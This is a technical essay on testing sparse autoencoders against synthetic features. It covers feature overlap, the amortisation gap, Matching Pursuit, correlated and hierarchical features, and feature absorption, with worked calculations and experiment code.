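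$$\rho_{\text{mm}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \neq i} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

The overlap measure is the average of each feature's highest absolute similarity to any other feature. It is 0 if all directions are perpendicular and 1 if every feature has an exact duplicate.

For random directions, one can calculate the expected value without generating any. The squared cosine similarity of two random directions in $D$ dimensions follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(D-1)/2$. If $F_D$ is its cumulative distribution function, the probability that none of the other $N - 1$ directions has a similarity above $x$ is

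$$P(\max \leq x) = \left[F_D(x^2)\right]^{N-1}$$

In 768 dimensions, the similarity of a single pair is typically about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$. But a feature in SynthSAEBench-16k has 16,383 chances of a close neighbour, and the closest one averages about 0.15. This function does the calculation:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import beta

def expected_overlap(n_features, dim):
    x = np.linspace(0, 1, 200_001)
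    cdf = beta.cdf(x**2, 0.5, (dim - 1) / 2) ** (n_features - 1)
    return (1 - cdf).mean()

expected_overlap(16_384, 768)    # about 0.15
```

The shortcut in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's paper, $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$, gives 0.11 because it lacks a factor of 2. The probability that a pair's similarity exceeds $x$ falls roughly as $e^{-Dx^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $1/N$ gives

$$x \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{D}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 9.70}{768}} = 0.16$$

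This is slightly too high because the exponential alone overestimates the probability, but it is close enough for planning an experiment. The function above gives the exact value.

Overlap depends only weakly on the number of features. Raising $\rho_{\text{mm}}$ from 0.15 to 0.20 in 768 dimensions would take about 30 million features, so changing the number of dimensions is much more practical. Pushing random directions apart also makes little difference at these sizes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that even the best possible arrangement has nearly the same $\rho_{\text{mm}}$ as random directions.

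The measure $\rho_{\text{mm}}$ covers only the closest neighbour, but an encoder receives interference from all the active features at once. If $K$ features of similar strength are active and their directions are random, their combined interference along any other direction is typically about $\sqrt{K/D}$ times the strength of one feature. This ratio is therefore worth reporting alongside $\rho_{\text{mm}}$.

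### Why smaller tests looked better

Results for SAEs were much better in earlier toy experiments. Conjecture's plain L1 SAE recovered nearly all of 512 features in 256 dimensions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* also reports high recovery on its synthetic benchmark of 1,000 independent features in 768 dimensions: 84.9% for TopK, 84.8% for BatchTopK and 83.7% for Matryoshka. Recovery with these same designs ranged from 99.9% to almost nothing in 100 dimensions.

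| | *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | SynthSAEBench-16k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,000 | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 | 768 |
| Features per dimension | 1.3 | 32 | 21 |
| Active features per sample | 10 | 20 | 34 |
| Similarity to the closest feature | About 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Typical interference, $\sqrt{K/D}$ | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
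| Latents in the SAE | 16,000 | 3,200 | 4,096 |

Crowding is the most obvious difference. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* notes that earlier tests typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs on language models often have 32 to 256 times as many latents as dimensions. But experimenters choose the number of latents, so we can't infer from it how many features a language model has. The table also shows that features per dimension is a poor measure of difficulty. SynthSAEBench-16k has two-thirds as many features per dimension as the 100-dimensional data but less than half the interference.

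Firing rates also affect recovery. TopK's recovery dropped from 99.9% to 43% when the rates became long-tailed, even though the directions were just as crowded and the average number of active features was the same. A test in which all features fire equally often would miss this drop.

Wide SAEs have an advantage when each feature is scored by its best-matching latent. An SAE with 16,000 latents for 1,000 features has 16 latents per feature, and latents that match nothing don't lower its score. When an SAE has only 3,200 latents for 3,200 features, every duplicate leaves some other feature without a latent.

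The threshold for calling a feature "recovered" also varies between papers. It was 0.8 in the 100-dimensional experiment and 0.95 in the 768-dimensional one. The easier data had the stricter threshold, so using the same threshold for both would widen the gap. In 100 dimensions or more, even a similarity of 0.8 is far above chance. Plotting the share of recovered features against the threshold avoids having to choose one.

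Recovery also depends on $k$. On the 768-dimensional data, where only ten features were active per sample, TopK recovered all the features with $k = 32$, 93.9% with $k = 64$ and 86.7% with $k = 128$. Setting the target L0 too high cannot explain the failures in 100 dimensions, where it already matched the data.

In the easier data, ReLU SAEs recovered none of the 1,000 features, and their average best similarity was 0.205, when random latents would score about 0.15. This is puzzling because Conjecture's L1 SAE succeeded with more features per dimension. The penalty weight may be responsible, since Conjecture found that recovery depended strongly on it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* also scores recovery differently, comparing the true features with encoder directions instead of decoder directions. Some of its ReLU results are inconsistent.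 For one variant, it reports 100% recovery with an average best similarity of 0.436, which is impossible at a threshold of 0.95 if both scores use the same similarities.

The paper also limits the largest similarity between any two features, to values from 0.05 to 0.5, to vary overlap directly. TopK's recovery stayed between 84% and 85%. But among 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest positive similarity is about 0.17, so limits of 0.2 and 0.5 change nothing. The experiment shows that reducing an already small overlap makes little difference, but it doesn't test large overlap.

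Its proposed remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that ties some latents to known feature directions. With 100 of the 1,000 true directions as anchors, BatchTopK's recovery of the other 900 rose from 84.8% to 89.4%. On a language model, researchers would have to estimate the anchors from labelled examples.

### What a simple encoder cannot compute

An SAE's encoder finds all the latents in one step, by computing weighted sums and setting many of them to zero. A slower method could search separately for the best sparse combination of decoder directions for each activation. The resulting difference in reconstruction error is called the amortisation gap. Leaving out the biases, it is

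$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \|a - W_{\text{dec}} f(a)\|_2^2 - \min_{z} \|a - W_{\text{dec}} z\|_2^2 \right]$$

where $f(a)$ is the encoder's output and $z$ can be any set of non-negative latents with at most $k$ active. "Amortised" means that one function, learned once, replaces a new search for every activation. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains, the gap is zero only if that function is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse code every time.

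*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE with the usual encoder must have an amortisation gap, even when compressed sensing shows that the correct code can be found.

The triangle of features in a plane shows why. Suppose the decoder has the three true directions and at most two features fire at a time, with any positive strengths. Each activation then has exactly one correct code, and a search can find it. When features 1 and 2 fire together, latent 1 should output the strength of feature 1, however strong feature 2 is. Latent 1's encoder direction must therefore be perpendicular to feature 2. For the same reason, it must be perpendicular to feature 3. No direction in the plane is perpendicular to both, so the encoder must get some samples wrong. A bias cannot fix this, because it adds the same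 amount for every sample.

The gap may be why the TopK SAE explained only 71% of the variance in the 100-dimensional experiment with long-tailed rates. If the features it recovered are the most frequent ones, they account for about 99% of firings, and using their true strengths would reconstruct nearly everything. Much of the missing 29% therefore probably comes from the encoder, although a similarity of 0.8 also allows for directions that are only approximately right.

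O'Neill and colleagues' theorem limits how well an SAE can read the strengths of features, but it doesn't limit how well the decoder can learn their directions. TopK has a simple encoder and still recovered 99.9% of the features with equal rates. The loss in accuracy from using a simple encoder can also be small. The linear probes on SynthSAEBench-16k, which also use a single weighted sum per feature, detected features with an F1 of 0.974. At that level of interference, simple encoders could do much better than most SAEs do.

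### Matching Pursuit and the effect of overlap

A more powerful encoder should shrink the gap. Matching Pursuit SAEs replace the encoder with a step-by-step search that uses only the decoder directions:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Compute the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction, and pick the latent with the largest.
3. Add this dot product to the latent's output, and subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
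4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $k$ picks. The final residual is the reconstruction error.

Training adjusts the decoder directions to reduce that error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a version without biases that always makes $k$ picks. It can pick the same latent several times, and the contributions then add up.

In the earlier triangle activation (1.5, 0.87), features 1 and 2 fire with strengths 2 and 1. An ordinary encoder misses feature 2, which leaves a squared error of 0.75. Matching Pursuit first picks latent 1, with an output of 1.5, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.87). This residual points partly along feature 2, so the second pick is latent 2, with an output of 0.75, and the squared error falls to 0.19. A third pick would return to latent 1 and raise its output to 1.88, close to the true value of 2.

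This works because the decoder directions were already correct. A search can also reconstruct activations well from wrong directions, and this is easier with fewer dimensions. The best match among 4,096 random directions removes about 0.9% of a residual's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7% in 768 and 5% in 256, and these chance gains accumulate over 25 picks.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect by varying the number of dimensions in SynthSAEBench from 256 to 1,536 while keeping its 16,384 features. By the formula above, $\rho_{\text{mm}}$ falls from about 0.26 at 256 dimensions to 0.11 at 1,536. All the SAEs had an L0 of 25. As overlap increased, explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit but fell for every other design. Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell, so its better reconstruction did not come from finding more of the true features.

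Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs overfit superposition noise, meaning that they can reach low reconstruction error without learning the right directions. Ordinary overfitting involves memorising training examples, but these SAEs also reconstruct new samples from the generator well. In a separate experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scaled all firing rates and the SAE's L0 together, and Matching Pursuit was again the only design whose explained variance rose as more features became active.

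The cause is less certain for two reasons. The sweep used the full benchmark, including correlations and trees, so part of the effect could depend on those structures. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents, so most features had no latent of their own and the search had something to fit on almost every sample. Repeating the sweep with independent features and 16,384 latents would show how much overlap contributes by itself.

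The sweep and the theorem are compatible. O'Neill and colleagues show that a simple encoder reads a given set of directions imperfectly, while the sweep suggests that training with a stronger encoder can produce a worse set of directions. A simple encoder may help because each latent must be useful after a single weighted sum, which limits how freely an SAE can combine unrelated directions.

One could test this explanation by training an SAE with a simple encoder, freezing its decoder, and then searching for the best code for each activation (inference-time optimisation). If F1 rises, the simple encoder was limiting detection. As a control, one could run Matching Pursuit on the true directions, so that any errors would come from the search and not from what the SAE had learned.

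## Testing correlated features

Merging correlated features can improve an SAE's training objective. If fur usually comes with ears, the SAE can use one latent for "fur and ears" instead of two. A latent for fur alone can also lower the SAE's average error by pointing slightly towards ears. In both cases the SAE reconstructs the data well with directions that match no single feature.

### When two features share a latent

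Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs learn common combinations of features, which they call composed features, instead of the features themselves in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Their data has two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes. Every sample contains exactly one colour and one shape, and the four combinations are equally common. Each feature's strength lies between 0 and 1.

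They used Elhage and colleagues' small network to compress the four values into two dimensions, and trained L1 SAEs on the compressed activations. The network stored the colours in opposite directions along one axis and the shapes in opposite directions along the other:

```
            circle
              |
    red ------+------ blue
              |
            square
```

A blue circle with strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 becomes the point (0.8, 0.3). An SAE that recovers the features has four latents along the axes, while one that learns combinations such as "blue circle" has four along the diagonals.

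In the simplest version, colour and shape always had equal strength. Anders and colleagues trained five SAEs from different seeds, and only one found any true features. They then varied the learning rate and the penalty weight over two orders of magnitude each, and only one combination gave an SAE that had mostly learned the true features. When they made the two strengths independent, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly. In a third version, 75% of the samples contained a colour or a shape alone. SAEs then found the true features more often, but still not reliably.

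Anders and colleagues also tried penalising similarity between decoder directions, which did not help. The four diagonals have the same angles between them as the four true directions, so such a penalty is equal for both sets.

### Whether the data favour the true features

Commenters on the post objected that the SAE has no information about which axes the experimenter chose. The plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the SAE can describe the data with any of them. On this view, an SAE that learns four opposed directions and reconstructs all the data has succeeded.

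One can check this objection by calculating what each solution would cost. With perfect reconstruction and decoder directions of length 1, the only remaining cost is the L1 penalty. By my arithmetic, the average L1 norm per sample is:

| Data | Latents on the true features | Latents on the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Independent strengths, one feature alone in 75% of samples | 0.63 | 0.77 |

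The objection is right when the two features have equal strengths. Every sample then lies on a diagonal, so "blue circle" describes the data better than "blue" plus "circle". Anders later agreed that the true features of this data set were not the ones assumed in the experiment.

With independent strengths, the L1 penalty is still lower for the diagonals, but only by 6%. The objection goes too far here, because the data do contain information about the axes. The points fill a square evenly, so their coordinates are independent when measured along its sides but not along its diagonals. A method that maximizes independence, such as independent component analysis, could therefore find the true features. An L1 SAE fails on this data because its loss penalizes the sum of the strengths rather than the dependence between them.

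The third version is the fairest test because the true features give an 18% lower loss than the diagonals, so an SAE that still learns the diagonals has failed to minimise its loss. Demian Till, whose argument about composed features prompted the experiment, suspected that such tiny SAEs have too few parameters to escape poor solutions. Anders replied that larger SAEs seemed to get stuck less often in preliminary runs.

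Two colours and two shapes are also unusual in having as many pairs as features. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 features but 100 pairs, so an SAE with 20 latents could not give every pair its own latent. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features as the sets of colours and shapes grow, unless some pairs remain very strongly correlated.

Before training on correlated data, an experimenter should compute the loss of the true dictionary and of an obvious alternative, such as one that merges pairs of correlated features. If the alternative has the lower loss, the test can show that the loss is unsuitable but not that training went wrong.

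### Hedging when latents are scarce

When an SAE has too few latents, its decoder directions tilt towards correlated features that have no latent of their own, as in the earlier example with three features. *Feature hedging* named this effect and showed that it depends on how the features are correlated.

Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and fire with strength 1. The SAE has a latent for A but none for B. The latent outputs 1 whenever A fires, and B accompanies A 40% of the time. If the decoder direction is $A + \beta B$, the squared error is $(1-\beta)^2$ when B is present and $\beta^2$ when it is not, so the average over A's firings is

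$$0.4(1-\beta)^2 + 0.6\beta^2$$

The correct direction, with $\beta = 0$, has an average error of 0.4. The lowest average error is 0.24, at $\beta = 0.4$. The decoder direction that minimizes the error is therefore $A + 0.4B$, which has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.4^2} = 0.93$ with A. The latent still fires at exactly the right times, but it adds some of B to every reconstruction, including the 60% of cases in which B is absent.

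A decoder bias changes the amount. The bias takes up the average amount of B in samples without A, and the latent only has to supply the difference:

$$\beta = P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

If B also fires in 10% of the samples without A, $\beta$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3. $\beta$ is zero when the features are independent and negative when B is less likely to fire with A than without it.

This formula matches most of what *Feature hedging* found when it trained an SAE with a single latent on two features:

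| Relation between A and B | B's rate with A | B's rate without A | Predicted $\beta$ | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Only A; the bias contains 0.2 of B |
| B fires only with A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | B's component is about a quarter of A's |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some B with a weak L1 penalty, none reported with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of B |

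In the second row, the component is slightly larger than predicted because the encoder also mixes in B, so the latent fires more strongly when B is present. Allowing for this raises the prediction to 0.24.

A strong L1 penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated. In that case, if the encoder contains some of B, the latent also fires on samples that contain B alone, and the penalty discourages these extra firings. The decoder should still tilt by about 0.1, but this is easy to overlook because its cosine similarity with A is still 0.995. When the correlation is negative, mixing makes the latent fire less, so the penalty does nothing to prevent the mixing.

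When *Feature hedging* gave the SAE a second latent, the SAE learned both features correctly, whether the correlation was positive or negative and even with the weak penalty. In this toy case, correlation caused errors only when the SAE was missing a latent.

Many small tilts can add up. If a feature has several companions without latents of their own, and all the feature directions are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the feature and its latent is $1/\sqrt{1 + \sum_i \beta_i^2}$. A hundred companions with a $\beta$ of 0.05 each would reduce it to 0.89, which is lower than in the worked case with a single companion.

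*Feature hedging* also looked for the effect in language models. It added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both this SAE and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should change as the new latents take over features that had been mixed into them. On Gemma-2-2B, the old directions shifted towards or away from the new ones by more than a random baseline at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the shift was much larger at 4,096 latents and below. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages removed a component from an older latent for a more general kind of link.

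### Too few active latents

A wide SAE can have the same problem if it is allowed too few active latents at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature fired in 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

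A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, to rule out a poor starting point as the cause of any errors. Training moved the SAE away from that solution. Each of the latents for the four other features mixed in some of the shared feature, but none of the other three. When the correlation was −0.4, the latents mixed in a negative amount of the shared feature. The mixing increased with the strength of the correlation and disappeared when the correlation was zero. It also increased as the L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

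A smaller example from the paper's appendix shows how mixing features can lower the error. Feature 1 fires alone in 40% of samples and together with feature 2 in another 40%, always with strength 1. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per sample. If each latent represents one feature, the SAE misses one feature whenever both fire, and the average squared error is 0.4. If latent 1 instead mixes features 1 and 2 in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, the error falls to 0.15.

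An even better solution for this data keeps latent 1 on feature 1 and points latent 2 along the sum of both features, which reduces the error to zero. Latent 2 is then a composed feature like "blue circle". This SAE has no L1 penalty, so a limit on the number of active latents is enough to favor merging.

The paper also proves that, for an SAE without biases, the correct solution is not a local minimum when samples contain more active features than the SAE may use. By the proof's formula, such an SAE would add a positive amount of one feature to the other's latent whenever the two fire together, even if they are independent or negatively correlated. In the experiments, independent features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The decoder bias probably explains the difference. As with hedging, it can absorb the average of what the SAE leaves out, so the latents only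 take up deviations from that average.

The effect is large enough to make an incorrect SAE reconstruct its inputs better than a correct one. In a larger test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 active features. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true feature directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting sparsity against reconstruction, and that plot would favor the trained SAE over the correct one.

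Setting the L0 too high also caused errors, but milder ones. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas with an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. The SAE learned the right features when the L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when it rose from 2 to 11. If the right L0 is unknown, it is safer to start too high and lower it during training.

Anyone who repeats this test should measure the true L0 on a sample, because the experiment is about small errors in L0. The paper describes firing rates that fall evenly from 0.345 to 0.05, which would add up to 9.9 active features, not 11.

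### Choosing the L0 from the decoder

On a language model nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from how similar the decoder directions are to one another:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{L(L-1)} \sum_{i<j} |w_i \cdot w_j|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents and the $w_i$ are the decoder directions, scaled to length 1. Latents that have absorbed the same feature resemble each other. For example, if one latent points along $A + 0.4C$ and another along $B + 0.4C$, their cosine similarity is 0.14, even though A, B and C are perpendicular. The experimenter trains SAEs at several values of L0 and looks for the value that gives the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$.

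In the test with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the features overlapped because they had 40 dimensions instead of 100. For an SAE with only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. The right L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width. This supports an L0 of 25 for SAEs with 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench-16k. Even at the best L0, the narrow SAE mixed features, because it was also hedging.

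On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best at around the same L0. Above 200, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat for one Gemma layer, with its minimum somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using it to rule out an L0 that is far too low, not to find an exact value. Most public SAEs for which they found an L0 have one below 100.

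A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ is no evidence that the directions are right. In the experiment with colours and shapes, the diagonal latents have the same $c_{\text{dec}}$ as the true ones. A random decoder also has a low $c_{\text{dec}}$, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Comparing $c_{\text{dec}}$ only makes sense between SAEs of the same design and width.

### Why correlation had little effect on SynthSAEBench

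Correlation did very little damage in the published tests on SynthSAEBench-16k, although the toy experiments suggest it should do a lot, because most features there have no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with an L0 of 25 while raising the correlation scale from 0 to 0.25. Explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, an exception they attribute to dead latents. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear trend. Changing the rank from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.

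Rising explained variance with falling F1 is what one would expect if SAEs mix correlated features. But the correlations in these tests were too weak to show how much damage mixing can do. The typical correlation between two features' Gaussian values is $s^2\sqrt{r}$, where $s$ is the scale and $r$ the rank. For the standard benchmark, this is only

$$s^2\sqrt{r} = 0.1^2 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.05$$

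The same arithmetic gives the typical size of a correlation in the other tests. These are calculations from the published formulas, not measurements:

| Setting | Scale | Rank | Typical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.1 | 25 | 0.05 |
| Strongest setting in the scale test | 0.25, which the generator shrinks to about 0.13 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Lowest rank tested | 0.075 | 1 | 0.006 |
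| Highest rank tested | 0.075 | 100 | 0.06 |

These correlations apply to the Gaussian values that determine which features fire. Their effect on the firings also depends on how common the features are. The next table shows how often B accompanies A when both have the same firing rate, with the resulting $\beta$ for an SAE that has no latent for B:

| Gaussian correlation | B's rate with A, if both fire in 20% of samples | $\beta$ | B's rate with A, if both fire in 1% of samples | $\beta$ |
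|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.02 | 1.4% | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 0.11 | 3.4% | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 38% | 0.23 | 8.7% | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.37 | 19% | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 65% | 0.56 | 38% | 0.37 |

At the benchmark's typical correlation of 0.05, hedging hardly changes a latent's direction. If the 4,096 latents represent the most frequent features, the other 12,288 features are so rare that, by a rough calculation, their random correlations even together lower a latent's cosine similarity with its feature by less than 0.001. Some pairs are more strongly correlated by chance, but a feature's strongest correlation with any other feature is typically only about 0.2.

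Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that overlap and hierarchy hide the effect of correlation. Hierarchy is itself a strong form of correlation, and the trees were present at every setting, including a scale of 0. The sweep therefore added weak correlations to data that already had strong ones. The ranking of SAE designs was stable under this change, but this does not show that SAEs can handle strong correlations.

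### A test with strongly correlated pairs

A more sensitive test would make a few pairs of features strongly correlated, leave all other features independent, and score the pairs separately. A commenter on the post by Anders and colleagues suggested this after Anders noted that Conjecture's earlier test had averaged its scores over all features. Such an average barely changes when only a few latents get worse. If 40 of 4,096 latents dropped from a cosine similarity of 1 to 0.93, the average would fall by only 0.0007.

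The code below sets up 100 perpendicular features in 128 dimensions. Twenty A features each fire in 20% of samples, and each has a partner B feature that fires in 10%. The other 60 features are independent and each fire in 20%. The B features are the rarest, so a narrow SAE should leave them out.

```python
import torch

rates = torch.cat([torch.full((20,), 0.2),    # A features
                   torch.full((20,), 0.1),    # their partners, B
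                   torch.full((60,), 0.2)])   # independent features
directions = torch.linalg.qr(torch.randn(128, 100))[0].T

def sample(rho, batch, n_pairs=20):
    g = torch.randn(batch, len(rates))
    a, b = g[:, :n_pairs], g[:, n_pairs:2 * n_pairs]
    g[:, n_pairs:2 * n_pairs] = rho * a + (1 - rho**2) ** 0.5 * b
    fires = g > torch.special.ndtri(1 - rates)
    strengths = fires * (1 + 0.2 * torch.randn_like(g)).relu()
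    return strengths @ directions, fires

def mixing(decoder, n_pairs=20):              # one direction per row
    w = torch.nn.functional.normalize(decoder, dim=1)
    sim = w @ directions.T
    i = torch.arange(n_pairs)
    best = sim[:, :n_pairs].argmax(dim=0)     # latent closest to each A
    return sim[best, i], sim[best, n_pairs + i]
```

For each A feature, the second function finds the nearest latent and returns its cosine similarity with A and with B. Dividing the similarity with B by the similarity with A gives the latent's $\beta$. The experimenter can compare this with the difference between B's firing rates with and without A, measured on a large sample. With `rho` at 0.8, B fires in 40% of the samples with A, as in the worked case, and in 2.6% of the samples without A, so the predicted $\beta$ is 0.37.

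Three SAEs separate the possible causes of mixing:

| SAE | Latents | L0 | Expected $\beta$ at a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full width, correct L0 | 100 | 18 | 0 |
| Full width, low L0 | 100 | 16 | Positive |
| Narrow, with an L0 to match | 80 | 16 | About 0.37, or slightly more if the encoder mixes too |

All three also need a control with independent features, where `rho` is 0. Testing intermediate correlations would show whether the damage grows gradually or starts at some threshold.

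The first SAE in the table gives the most informative result. Judging by the small toy experiments, it should separate the pairs, but those experiments used no more than 50 features. If it mixes the pairs even after longer training, correlation can cause errors in an SAE with enough latents and the correct L0. Reducing the space to 64 dimensions would then show whether overlap makes such errors more likely. The 100 directions can no longer all be perpendicular in 64 dimensions, so the experimenter has to subtract the similarity between A and B from the latent's similarity with B.

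Negative values of `rho` test negative correlation, but only common features can show much of an effect. Two features that each fire in 20% of samples but never together have a $\beta$ of −0.25. If each fires in 1% of samples, $\beta$ cannot go below about −0.01, because they would rarely fire together even if they were independent.

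## Testing hierarchical and mutually exclusive features

A child feature never fires without its parent. This extreme form of correlation can cause errors even when an SAE has a latent for every feature.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such an error in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on most tokens that start with S and detected them with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component, turning off the "short" latent no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They called this feature absorption because the specific latent takes on part of the general latent's function.

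### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a parent P fires in 30% of samples and its child C in 40% of those, or 12% of all samples. The two directions are perpendicular, both features have strength 1, and the SAE has two latents and no biases. It can reconstruct the data perfectly in two ways:

| | Correct solution | Absorbed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires on | Every P (30%) | P without C (18%) |
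| Child latent fires on | Every C (12%) | Every C (12%) |
| Child latent's decoder direction | C | P + C |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Average L1 norm | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Parent latent's recall | 1 | 0.6 |
| Parent latent's F1 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the absorbed solution, the parent latent's encoder direction is P − C, so its activation is 1 when the parent feature fires alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when both features fire. The child latent then reconstructs both features by itself. It still fires exactly when the child feature does, but its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the child feature.

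L1 falls by less than L0 because decoder directions have length 1. The vector P + C has length 1.41, so the child latent must output 1.41 instead of 1.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss also falls along the way from the first solution to the second. Let the child latent take over a share δ of the parent. When both features fire, the parent latent outputs 1 − δ and the reconstruction stays perfect. In their proof, which lets the decoder direction grow longer, the L1 norm on these samples is 2 − δ. With decoder directions of length 1, it is

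$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This also falls steadily, from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. The correct solution is therefore not a local minimum for an L1 SAE. The proof considers only one path away from that solution, so it doesn't show that training must end in full absorption.

Under a limit on L0, partial absorption doesn't help, because the parent latent counts as active until its output reaches zero. A BatchTopK SAE also has no sparsity penalty, so absorption reduces its error only if its L0 is too low for the correct solution. At an average L0 of 0.30, the correct solution would leave out one feature whenever both fire, for an average squared error of 0.12, while the absorbed solution has no error. At 0.42, neither solution has any error.

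Overlap between parent and child also changes the L1 incentive. If their cosine similarity is $c$, the combined vector has length $\sqrt{2 + 2c}$. At a similarity of 0.5, the absorbed solution's L1 norm rises from 0.35 to 0.39, close to the correct solution's 0.42. At −0.5, it falls to 0.30. Absorption reduces L0 by the same amount at every angle, so overlap should matter more for L1 SAEs than for the other designs.

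### Absorption in small experiments

Chanin and colleagues tested an L1 SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 fired in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each, all with strength 1. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could fire only with feature 0, feature 1's latent absorbed feature 0, and feature 0's latent did not fire whenever feature 1 was present. The latents for the other two features remained correct. The firing rates and directions were the same in both runs, so the hierarchy must have caused the change.

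When the features' strengths varied, absorption became partial, because a latent that adds the parent and child directions in a fixed proportion cannot reproduce a parent whose strength changes between samples. When the parent and child both had strength 1, the child latent output 1.27 and the parent latent output 0.22. If the decoder directions have length 1, the child latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent and the parent latent supplied the remaining 0.22. When the parent's strength was 0.90, the parent latent output 0.12. At 0.75 it output 0, because the child latent already supplied slightly more of the parent than was needed.

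Standard recall would miss most of this error because it counts a latent as firing even if its activation is 0.22 instead of 1. The latent's recall can therefore be close to 1 even though another latent supplies three-quarters of what it should contribute.

In a third variant, the child fired without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent output 1 when the parent fired alone and 0.67 when both features fired, so absorption was weaker but still present. This result is harder to explain by the loss. The child latent added about 0.3 of the parent even when the parent was absent, which gives a squared error of roughly 0.1 on those samples, or about 0.005 averaged over the child's firings. The L1 norm fell by about 0.27, but at the penalty weight given for the main experiment, 0.00003, that lowers the loss by less than 0.00001. Either the weight was higher in this run or training had not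 reached the minimum. Starting a run from the correct solution could show which explanation holds.

The BatchTopK version used 12 features. The parent fired in 40% of samples, the child in 60% of those, and the other ten features independently in 15% each. The SAE again showed clear absorption. At these rates the true L0 is 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14, but the SAE's $k$ is 2 in the text. (It is 12 in a caption, which would impose no sparsity on 12 latents.) The absorbed solution averages only 1.9 active latents, so it fits the limit of 2, but the correct solution doesn't. The experiment therefore shows that BatchTopK SAEs can absorb features when $k$ is slightly too low. Repeating it with $k$ at 2.2 would show whether they also absorb features when $k$ is high enough.

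Absorption requires the parent latent to have different encoder and decoder directions, P − C and P respectively. A tied SAE uses the same direction for both, so it cannot learn this solution. In small tests with constant strengths and enough latents, tied SAEs recovered a parent and its children exactly. But exact recovery is not guaranteed, even in the two-feature example. Latents along P + C and P − C also reconstruct every sample perfectly with a tied encoder, and their average L1 norm is lower than that of the true features if the child accompanies the parent more than 41% of the time.

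Tied SAEs also failed when latents were scarce. In a test with 20 features and five latents, two child features had latents but their shared parent did not. Each child's latent contained some of the parent and a negative amount of the other child. Reducing the space from 20 or more dimensions to 19, which made the features overlap slightly, produced similar but noisier mixing.

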